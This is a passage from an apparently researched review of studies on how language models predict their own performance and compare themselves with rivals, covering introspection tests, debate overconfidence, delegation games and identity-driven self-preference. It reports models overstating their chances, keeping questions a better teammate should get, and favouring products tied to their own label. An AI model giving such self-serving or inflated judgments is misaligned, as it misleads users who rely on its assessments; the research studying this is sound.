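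To judge its own capability on a question, a model has to know the correct answer as well as the answer it will give. It could predict exactly what it would write and still be wrong about its score.

A correlation also ignores the overall level of the scores, which matters more for a comparison with a rival. Suppose one model scores 90% in law, 80% in history and 70% in physics, and its rival scores 70%, 60% and 50%. A forecast of 70%, 60% and 50% correlates perfectly with both sets of scores, although it is 20 points too low for the first model. So the Capability correlations test whether a model can predict which subjects are hard for it, but not whether it can predict how far it is ahead of or behind a rival.

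Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted higher scores on Capability when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general, which is consistent with the favourable bias they found elsewhere. They did not ask any model to compare itself with a named competitor.

### The dispute over introspection

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for privileged access. It defines introspection as a model reporting a fact about itself that a stronger model could not report when given the first model's training data. One of its examples is the statement "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". This would not be introspective if the model had received many corrections on such problems, because another model could draw the same conclusion from them, but it could be if the model had received none.

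The researchers tested whether models could predict simple features of a model's response to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. The researchers trained Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, then tested how well both predicted Llama's responses to new kinds of prompts. Llama was correct 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, was correct 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

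Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any examples of predictions about its new behaviour. Its self-predictions still matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour only 21.7% of the time. This would be hard to explain if the model had simply memorised facts about itself.

This is a positive result by the outsider standard, but a narrow one. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after the user challenged it (76.5% against 74.5%). Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own behaviour by working out its reply internally and then identifying the property it was asked about. If so, the method would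 be little use for judging how well the model would do on a programming job that takes hundreds of lines of code.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that the two models in such a comparison may be too different. The same training shapes a model's behaviour and its answers about that behaviour, so the answers may match the behaviour without introspection. A nearly identical model would be a better outsider. The 21 open models they tested included versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers from which training started.

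Song and colleagues used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They measured which sentence a model considered more probable, and separately asked it which was better English. They then compared each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this trend would predict for two identical models.

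This result doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, because Song and colleagues did no training in self-prediction. Before such training, Binder and colleagues' models were also about as accurate as a rule that always guesses the most common response. The disagreement is mainly about what training adds, and attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on identical records to predict how a model's answer would change if the question changed. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself. The paper cites another 2026 study that did find an advantage with the same two models, on a narrower task about hints. The effect may be fragile, or it may take more training to appear across a wider range of tasks.

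Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour, much as training changed the solving ability of Yang and colleagues' small models. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but their predictions then partly described how they had behaved before the training. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other evaluations.

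The most favourable recent evidence does not depend on training. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, made decisions and explained them. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease, for example. Another model then predicted what the first model would decide about a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement in prediction accuracy that the explanation produced. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the improvement is 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30%. The models' own explanations scored between 11% and 37%.

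Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped predictors less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. Song and colleagues' objection still partly applies, since two models can reach the same answer by different criteria. Between 5% and 15% of the models' explanations of their own answers also led every predictor to the wrong conclusion. And a model can know what its decision depends on without knowing whether the decision is correct.

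Some researchers require more than an advantage over outsiders. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds the condition that a report should come from monitoring the process behind a decision, not from a stored fact about the model. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, but doesn't think the prediction experiments show this kind of monitoring. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. The programmer can ignore the monitoring condition, because a correct stored fact about the chatbot's ability would be just as useful as an observed one.

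### Knowing whether an answer will be right

To judge its own ability, a model needs a more specific kind of privileged access, namely private information about whether its answers are correct. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tested for this by training models to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether a particular model would answer it correctly. Llama3-70B predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's success with 78.2% accuracy. However, Llama3-70B answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have worked about as well, and the near-tie is weak evidence that models lack private information.

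Their other experiments are more informative. When the predictors could also see the answer Llama had written, Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's better knowledge of the subject matter, which helps it notice mistakes. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. It distinguished Qwen3-8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's record. The version trained on all eight had eight times as many examples, but most came from other models, so what it learned about them evidently carried over to Qwen3-8B.

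The general predictor also worked for models that were not in its training data. On Qwen3-32B, its AUROC was 0.877, against 0.876 for a predictor trained specifically on that model. It was less reliable on a new type of question. It still ranked answers well on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but its expected calibration error was 10.5 points, compared with 2.3 for a predictor trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the new data reduced the error to 3.1 points. Someone who needs to know when to trust a model may therefore get better estimates from a record of several models' results than from the model itself.

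Including the name of the model that wrote an answer improved the predictor's accuracy modestly. In a version that showed the predictor only the chosen option, removing the name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. Most of what the predictor had learned was about the questions and answers.

There is some evidence that models use information about their own confidence when they act. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tested this with a game, rather than self-reports, in which models either answered a question or passed it to a teammate. After the study controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length, many models' choices still correlated with whether they had answered the question correctly in an earlier test, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions. The study did not use a second model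 as an outsider for comparison, so part of the correlation may reflect clues that an outsider could also see and that the controls missed.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) did include outsiders, and it found a reason earlier comparisons might have missed private information. Paired models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so an outsider that can predict its own success will usually predict another model's too. To remove this overlap, the researchers tested their predictors only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

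Ashuach and colleagues predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly by using *probes*, simple classifiers that take as input a model's internal activity after it has read the question. Over all questions, probes of other models did about as well as probes of the model itself. On the factual questions where two models disagreed, the model's own probe did better in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. It had no advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues think this is because recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on the problem itself.

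This result meets the outsider standard, but only for factual questions and by a small margin. It comes from a separate classifier that the researchers trained to interpret the model's internal activity. That activity could contain information that is missing from the model's answer when a user asks how confident it is. None of these studies found that a model's stated confidence in its answers is more accurate than a well-informed outsider's prediction.

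Only the questions on which two models disagree affect which of them scores higher on a test, since all the others add equally to both totals. On those questions, even the probes were only slightly better than chance. Ashuach and colleagues report that, for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, the model's own probe improved on the best outsider's AUROC by 0.034, which closed 6.8% of the gap to a perfect score. Those two figures imply an AUROC of about 0.50 for the best outsider and 0.53 for the model's own probe. Even full access to its own internal activity would therefore have given a system little help in predicting which of the disputed questions it would get right.

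## How models judge their chances against an opponent

A chatbot that predicts it will fix 80% of a set of bugs may still predict that it will lose to a competitor it expects to fix 90%. How well a model predicts its own results therefore doesn't show how it compares itself with others. Researchers have studied these comparisons by asking models for their chances of winning a debate, having them play a guessing game against different kinds of opponent, and letting them pass questions to a teammate.

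### Two debaters and one winner

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal that had to quote the opponent's claims, and a closing speech. After writing each speech, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. While writing, it could read only the speeches from earlier rounds, so it wrote its opening without seeing the opponent's case.

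The models gave themselves an average chance of 72.9% after the opening, 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the closing speech. You don't need to know who won to see that these figures are too high. Let *q* be the first debater's true chance of winning, so that the second debater's is 1 − *q*. If they estimate their own chances at *p*₁ and *p*₂, their errors add up to

(*p*₁ − *q*) + (*p*₂ − (1 − *q*)) = *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1.

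The two debaters' true chances of winning must add up to 100%, so their average overconfidence can be calculated without knowing either debater's true chance. Two estimates of 72.9% add up to about 146%, which is 46 points too high, or 23 points per debater on average. By the end of the debate, the sum was about 167% and the average overconfidence was 33 points.

This test measures only the pair's combined error. Estimates of 90% and 56% could come from a strong debater that is exactly right and a weak one that overestimates its chances by 46 points. If both estimate 50% when one of them is certain to win, the estimates add up to 100% and the test detects no error.

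In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with a stated chance of winning above 75%. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is too strong for any single debate, since two card players can each hold a good hand and have good reason to expect to win. But if both sides' estimates are calibrated, their averages over many debates must add up to 1. Hidden information also explains little at the end of a debate, when the only thing a model hadn't read was its opponent's closing speech.

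The true odds are clearer when a model debates a copy of itself. Prasad and Nguyen ran three versions of this experiment, with 60 debates in each. The table shows the average chance of winning that models stated in each of the four experiments.

| Opponent | After opening | After closing | Debates with both sides above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| A copy, described as equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
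| The same, with ratings visible to both sides | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| A copy, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

The average opening figure of 50.0% in the last row partly reflects copying, since OpenAI's o3-mini repeated 50% every time. It also hides differences between models, from 36% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for GPT-4o mini. Still, the models' confidence rose by 7 points during debates they had been told were even.

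The side a model argued for doesn't explain the excess confidence. In the debates between different models, a jury of AI judges gave the opposition about 70% of the wins, so a model could have put its chances at 70% in opposition and 30% in proposition. Those estimates would still have averaged 50%, because each debate has one debater on each side.

Describing the opponent as stronger had little effect on models' opening estimates. In another version of the experiment, Prasad and Nguyen told models that they faced a highly skilled debater, although the opponent was again a copy of the same model. The average opening estimate was 63.9%, almost the same as against an opponent described as an equal. The description did reduce the later rise in estimates, from 11 percentage points to 7. In debates between different models, a small version of DeepSeek R1 with 14 billion parameters was the most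 confident, at 79%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate was 67%. Prasad and Nguyen found no relation between overconfidence and a model's size or benchmark results.

The experiment shows that the debaters' estimates of their chances were too high on average. It could not establish whether the more confident debater won more often, because the AI judges disagreed with each other and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer ones.

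College debaters in an earlier study put their chances of winning at 65% on average, so people are overconfident too. Their estimates varied much more than the models' did, with a standard deviation of 35 points compared with 8. Prasad and Nguyen suggest that people adjust more to the circumstances of a particular debate.

Several things could explain why models grow more confident during a debate. A debater has to argue for its own side, models tend to trust text they have written, and a contest may encourage exaggeration. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), researchers told losing models that they would be "removed from the platform", and in interviews afterwards the models often admitted to competing too hard. But loyalty to one's own side can't be the whole explanation. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debated questions about cause and effect and could change their answers. A model that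 did so often became more confident in its opponent's answer than it had been in its own. The researchers had told both models to be confident, so their confidence levels are hard to interpret.

*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) measured confidence in debates about questions with known answers. On hard arithmetic problems, a Ministral model reported 98.1% confidence on average but was right 14.4% of the time. Debate also made confidence a weaker sign that an answer was right. On difficult academic questions, a Qwen model that revised its work alone was 4.2 points more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. When it debated, the gap was only 1.4 points.

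When Prasad and Nguyen asked models to consider why the opponent might win, the models' confidence rose only from 67% to 70% over the debate. The instruction prevented most of the rise seen without it, but the opening estimate was still far above 50%.

### Guessing how well others reason

How a model plays against its opponents can also show how far it expects them to reason. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) used a game in which every player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a player who expects them should pick 33, and a player who expects everyone to pick 33 should pick 22. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0, the game's Nash equilibrium, which means that if everyone picks 0, nobody can do better by switching. In a large group, a player who is trying to win and picks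 20 must expect an average of about 30. A lower guess implies that the player expects the others to reason further.

Kim had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play 50 times under each of three descriptions of their opponents: "humans", "other AI models" and "AI models like you". For 21 of the models, the median guesses were 20 against humans and 0 against both other AIs and AIs like themselves. Kim calls these 21 models self-aware and infers that they rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans.

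Median guesses were 20 points lower against AIs than against humans, which is a large difference. All 21 models show it, but this is less impressive because Kim chose them partly for guessing significantly lower against AIs. The seven models left out included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which guessed 50 against every opponent, and GPT-4.1 nano, which always guessed 0.

Models guessed only slightly lower against AIs like themselves than against other AIs. The average gap between the medians was 1.15 points, and only 8 of the 21 models had a lower median against AIs like themselves. Twelve models already guessed 0 against other AIs and could go no lower, a limitation that Kim acknowledges. Average guesses can show smaller differences, and 20 of the 21 models had a lower average against AIs like themselves. Kim's selection excluded models whose median guess was higher against AIs like themselves, which favours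 this result, but the direction holds for 23 of all 28 models.

The prompt describes the opponents, so even a reliable gap might only mean that a model finds opponents like itself easier to predict. If it expects them to follow the same argument it is following, it has a reason to choose 0 even if it doesn't think they reason better than other AIs.

A guess of 20 against people also does not show that a model has a low opinion of them. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) lists the average first guesses of real players, which were 36.7 in a laboratory experiment and 25.5 and 22.1 in two newspaper contests. The winning numbers were two-thirds of those averages, or about 24.5, 17.0 and 14.7. A guess of 20 is within that range, so a model could have chosen it because it knew this literature, without having any opinion about human reason in general.

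The guess of 0 is a worse forecast against other AIs. When Kim described the opponents as other AI models, the average guess across all 28 models was 8.6, so the winning number would have been about 5.8 had they played each other. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose median guess was 5, would have beaten the twelve models that typically guessed 0. Those twelve either overestimated the other AIs or gave the textbook solution without accounting for who was playing, and we can't tell which from their guesses alone.

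Dagaev, an economist at HSE University in Russia, and his colleagues compared models' guesses with the results of 16 earlier experiments on people. The study first appeared as *Strategizing with AI* (Dagaev, Paklina and Parshakov, 2024), and the published version tested models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, the models guessed close to 0 when told that they faced game theorists and much higher against first-year students. They adjusted to their opponents but overestimated how rationally people play, and often lost by guessing too low.

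This need not contradict Kim's conclusion that models think of humans as inferior reasoners, because a model can rate people below AIs and still rate them too highly. For example, a guess of 20 would have been about 4.5 points too low against the laboratory players.

A two-player version of the game helps to separate reasoning from beliefs about opponents, because the lower number always wins. If the guesses are 0 and 30, for example, the average is 15 and the target is 10, which is closer to 0 than to 30. So 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) uses this version to identify people who reason well, and the larger game to study what people believe about their opponents. The models in the HSE study failed to find the best strategy for two players, so their low guesses in larger groups are weak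 evidence that they had worked the game out.

Researchers can also tell a model exactly how its opponents reason, as in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026). In the two-thirds game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A model that is told its opponents guess at random should answer 33. If it still answers 0, it is repeating the textbook solution instead of using what it was told about its opponents.

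A model can play well without judging its opponent accurately. In *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), training a model on good behaviour improved its winnings in a repeated game, but its forecasts of the opponent's next action had a mean squared error of 0.131, more than twice the 0.052 of a constant forecast.

Whether AI systems are better strategists than people depends on the game. *Not Yet* (2026) entered strategies from people and language models in a Colonel Blotto tournament. In this game, each player divides a fixed number of soldiers among several battlefields and wins those where they have placed more than the opponent. No single division is best against every opponent. The people's strategies systematically beat the models' strategies, many of which resembled simple templates.

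### Passing a question to a teammate

In Ackerman's game, a model can answer a question or pass it to a teammate, so it also has to compare itself with someone else. It first sees which earlier questions the teammate answered correctly, and in some versions it sees its own results too. The goal is to maximise the team's correct answers, so the model should pass whenever its teammate is more likely to be right.

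A model asked for its confidence may output "90%" because confident answers are common in its training text, and there is no penalty if the figure is wrong. In the game, a model that keeps a question its teammate would have answered correctly can lose the team a point. It also doesn't give a confidence rating, so it can't succeed by producing a plausible one. But its choices are harder to interpret than a number, because a model that keeps too many questions may overrate itself, underrate its teammate or just tend to answer whatever it is asked.

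Models' choices correlated with their correctness in an earlier test at 0.3 at best, which has only modest practical value. Suppose a model can answer half of 100 questions and its teammate is right 60% of the time on every kind of question. If the model knew exactly which questions it could answer, it would keep those 50 and pass the rest, and the team would get 50 + 30 = 80 right. If it keeps 50 questions and its choices correlate with its correctness at 0.3, it gets 65% of them right. The team then scores 32.5 + 30 = 62.5, only slightly more than the 60 it would score if the model passed everything.

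Part of the weakness arises because a model's uncertainty was an unreliable guide to whether it was right. Ackerman also compared the choices with how uncertain a model had been in the earlier test, measured by how widely it spread its probability over the possible answers. This correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, so models made somewhat better use of their uncertainty than one would infer from the first figure.

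A team of two that uses its members well should beat its better member working alone. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model to do so, by 5.4 percentage points on difficult science questions and 8.6 points on obscure facts. In most cases, the team did substantially worse than its better member alone.

Nearly all the models passed more questions to a better teammate, so they took some account of the teammate's record. But some rarely passed even when the record showed that the teammate was always right. OpenAI's four models were biased towards answering in all but one of their tests, and GPT-5 was the most extreme. Ackerman suspects that this bias comes partly from the training that gives these models their personality. Several models also misjudged which questions they were good at, passing more of the factual questions that asked for a number although they did better than average on those.

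*MAS-Orchestra* (2026) reports a similar reluctance in models that coordinate other models. Those trained to reason at length tended to solve the task first and then hand it to a single helper, even when the helper was better at it. The models may have learned this in training, since developers reward them for solving problems. Someone who relied on such a model to choose between itself and a stronger one would often get the wrong answer.

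*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) gave a related test to 28 models, including newer ones from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series. The model plays a character in a story in which others move objects between containers and people enter and leave the room. Before one player has to say what a container holds, the model can give up half a point to ask or tell someone what is inside. A right answer earns the player's team a point. The model should ask its teammate if it has to answer but left the room while others stayed. Asking wastes half a point if the model saw the last move.

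When they had to act without writing out their reasoning, the newest models were about as good as people at recognising what a teammate didn't know, but none was much better than chance at recognising its own ignorance. With written reasoning, several recent models matched the ten human participants on both. The rules of the game did not cause the gap between judging a teammate's knowledge and judging their own, since it also appeared when six models answered direct one-word questions about the same stories without reasoning. They were right 95% of the time about the teammate's knowledge but 61.5% of the time about their own.

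These percentages show that a model can judge another party well but itself poorly, though letting it reason first may help considerably. They don't apply to the programmer's question, because knowing that you have missed an event is a different skill from knowing that you can't fix a bug.

### When words, play and choices disagree

GPT-5 produced seemingly opposite results in two of these experiments. In the guessing game, it typically picked 0 against other AIs, as if it expected them to reason perfectly. In the delegation game, it had the strongest bias towards answering questions itself. Kim tested a version that reasoned at length and Ackerman tested one that didn't, which may explain some of the difference. The results are also compatible, because a model can rate other systems highly and still tend to answer whatever it is asked.

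Each measure can be wrong for a different reason. Stated confidence changes with the wording of the prompt, as it did in the debates between copies. In a well-known game, a model may choose its move from a solution it has learned rather than by judging its opponent. Researchers can check a choice to delegate against both parties' results, but that choice also reflects habits unrelated to ability. A model could easily rank above its rivals on one measure and below them on another.

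The size of the bias also depends on the task. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) compared models' answers to questions with known solutions. One of the stronger models preferred its own answers to those of other models 73% of the time, but its true win rate was 66%. Weaker models underestimated themselves. Because the bias varies this much, neither the stronger model's 7-point error nor the 23 points of overconfidence in the debates is a suitable correction for a chatbot's claims about programming.

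Even an unbiased model would need to know something about its opponent to judge its chances. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, asked models to identify which family of models had written a text. They were best at recognising their own family. Accuracy was 33.8% when the writer had been released before the end of the identifying model's training data, and 14.9% when it had been released later. A model that must judge a rival only from its work will therefore know least about new rivals.

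## What models say about named rivals and their makers

Often the programmer gives the chatbot only the competitor's name. Without a search tool or a sample of the competitor's work, the chatbot has to answer from the information in its training text about that name and its own, and that information is usually out of date. Experiments suggest that such answers depend heavily on which name the chatbot takes to be its own.

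### A preference that follows the label

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* covers five studies and about 20,000 queries. Most of them used a word-association task. The model receives two names, such as "GPT" and "Gemini", and a list of words, half positive (love, success, smart) and half negative (hate, failure, dumb). It writes one of the two names after each word. The score is the percentage of words where the model puts its own name after a positive word or the rival's name after a negative one, so 50% means no preference.

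In their public web versions, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each favoured themselves over each of the other two on 87% to 98% of the words. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini on 98%, and Gemini favoured itself over GPT on 93%. At most one of these two preferences could match which system was better.

The researchers then repeated the test on GPT-4o through its API, which lets programmers send requests directly to the model. The preference disappeared, with scores of 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini. The researchers suspected that GPT-4o could no longer identify itself, because the web version has a system prompt that names the model and their API requests had none. To test this, they added one line to the system prompt that gave the model either its true identity or its rival's. The table shows how often each model then favoured its real name or its real maker.

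| Model | Preference measured | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | GPT over Claude | 91% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over Claude | 90% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
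| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |

GPT-4o's answers reversed when one line of the prompt changed, although its abilities and those of its rivals stayed the same. Its preference therefore did not reflect anything it had learned about the quality of GPT and Gemini, and is not evidence of their capability. The models even favoured "Kingo", an AI model the researchers had made up, when told that they were Kingo.

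Opinions about the companies' chief executives changed less. GPT-4o favoured Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman even when it was identified as ChatGPT, and telling it that it was Gemini strengthened this preference. The researchers think the identity labels had less effect here because the models had already learned about these well-known people.

The fifth study came closer to the programmer's question than tests of whether a model associates a name with "love". Models rated job applicants who had praised one of the models, security software built on one of them, and medical chatbots powered by one of them. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the model gave significantly higher ratings to the option linked to the identity it had been given. The differences were small, at most about half a rating point, but they could reverse a ranking. When GPT-4o had its true identity, it rated the safety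 of a GPT-powered medical chatbot at 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one at 4.61. When told that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT-powered chatbot at 4.57 and the Gemini-powered one at 5.12.

These four ratings separate the effect of the label from the model's other preferences. GPT's lead was +0.15 points in the first case and −0.55 in the second. The average, −0.20, is the preference that remains when the labels balance out, and half the difference, 0.35, is the effect of the label. So GPT-4o slightly favoured the Gemini product, but labelling the model as ChatGPT was enough to put the GPT product first. A deployed chatbot normally has only its true label, so its users see only the first pair of ratings.

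The identity experiments covered only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since replaced by newer models. Newer models don't all favour their makers. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked six models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, and some versions of the prompt mentioned investing in a particular company. The choice of company should barely affect the answer. Three Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no bias towards OpenAI, while Gemini 3.1 Pro put the probability about 1.2% higher when the company was Google. Users therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that every chatbot favours its maker to the same degree.

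### Mistaking good writing for one's own

A model that could recognise its own writing might have some independent knowledge of how it differs from its rivals. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words. All ten then tried to pick each text's author from a list of the ten names.

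The ten models correctly named the author of a text between 10% and 11% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. Only four or five of them ever named themselves. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right only about its own texts. On the longer texts, 97.7% of guesses named GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40% of those texts.

In a simpler test, the models were asked whether they had written a given text. They averaged 82% accuracy on short texts and 72% on long ones, below the 90% they would have scored by always answering "no". GLM-4.5 answered "yes" for nearly half of the texts.

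When Bai and colleagues asked "Who are you?", nine of the ten models named the right family every time, while the tenth, GLM-4.5, called itself Claude in half of its runs. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* reports that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both replied that they were Claude 2.0 when asked questions such as "Which version of Claude are you?" That wording presupposes that the model is Claude, so it may have caused some of the confusion.

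The reasoning that four of the models wrote before guessing helps explain why GPT and Claude received so much credit. These models often described GPT, Claude and sometimes Gemini as top-tier and attributed good writing to them. Some expected Chinese models to have stylistic limitations, or took "flash" in a model's name to mean that the model sacrificed depth for speed. GPT-5 attributed one text to Claude because it contained the pattern "not merely X but Y". The text was actually by Gemini, which used "not merely" more often than any other model in the study.

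An earlier experiment found a similar confusion between authorship and quality. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) had ten models write questions whose answers might help them recognise themselves. All ten answered the questions, and each then tried to pick out its own answer. When choosing between an answer from Claude 3 Opus and one from GPT-3.5, Opus picked its own 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own only 30% of the time.

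Weaker models generally claimed stronger models' answers as their own, and the pattern was much the same when Davidson and colleagues asked which answer the models preferred. The models seem to have chosen the best answer, whoever wrote it. If so, Opus scored 88% because its answers were better than GPT-3.5's, rather than because it recognised its own.

These findings conflict somewhat with the earlier result that models identify their own family best. Naming a family is easier than naming one of ten specific models, but accuracy did not improve when Bai and colleagues asked about families in a small preliminary test. Any ability models have to recognise themselves is too unreliable to support a comparison with a rival.

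When a model has no other evidence, the reputation of a model family may still be useful, since widely praised systems are often good. But a family name such as Claude or GPT covers models of very different ability, and its reputation comes from text written before the latest models existed.

### Rivals that appear after training ends

The training text of OpenAI's GPT-5 should contain no test scores or reviews of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-5's stated knowledge cutoff as September 2024, and *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives Claude Sonnet 4's release date as 22 May 2025, about eight months later. If a programmer asked GPT-5 which of the two wrote better code, and it had no search tool, its answer would be based on earlier Claude models, such as the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

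In one of the authorship tests, GPT-5 dismissed its own name, "gpt-5", as made up because it had no information that OpenAI had released such a model.

Outdated information about both systems does less damage than outdated information about one. Suppose that the latest models in the training text scored 60 for the chatbot's own family and 62 for the competitor's, while the current models score 75 and 80. A chatbot that compares the two old models will say that it is 2 points behind, when it is really 5 points behind. The error is the difference between the two families' gains:

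(80 − 62) − (75 − 60) = 3 points.

If the chatbot learns about its own improvement but not its competitor's, it will compare 75 with 62 and conclude that it is 13 points ahead. The error is now 18 points, which is all of the competitor's gain. This can easily happen because a system prompt may describe the developer's latest models but not anyone else's, as Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 does.

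A model could allow for this if it knew where its knowledge stopped. Qian and colleagues tested that with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including monthly inflation, share prices and interest-rate decisions. They first asked the model to choose the right value from a short list. In a separate prompt, they asked it to choose again and say whether it knew the answer or was guessing. To measure knowledge, they left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. On the remaining questions, random guessing would have been right about 27% of the time.

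Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after the second quarter of 2021, but it kept claiming to know the answers for another seven quarters, until the first quarter of 2023. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but got only 36% to 37% right.

GPT-5 made the opposite mistake by underestimating what it knew. It answered 76% of the test facts correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the full set, and it correctly answered 61% of those it said it didn't know. The facts it claimed to know did stop in the third quarter of 2024, when its actual knowledge ended. A model can therefore be right about when its knowledge ends and still misjudge what it knows from before then.

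None of these facts concerned AI products, and the limit of a model's knowledge seems to depend on the subject. Pęzik and colleagues tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates when a model's answers suddenly got worse. For Llama-3.3-70B, they found drops in February and September 2023, about two years later than the limit Qian and colleagues found for economic data. Their results for three other models also show that the possible dates can differ.

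| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff given by the model | Date of last drop on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

All three models gave a training cutoff that was too early. An early date may make a model's answers about recent rivals more cautious, but it can also lead the model to deny having information that it has. Scores on the news questions did not always drop all at once. Claude Sonnet 4's average, out of 2, fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic added a smaller amount of recent text after the main training. If so, the model's answers may be much less informed about the newest rivals in its training text than about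 older ones.

### Favouring AI in general

A model could also overrate AI systems of every kind, including its competitors. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for this bias. They first asked the models for the five best options in investment, study, careers and business ideas. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. That alone doesn't prove bias, because AI might be among the best options.

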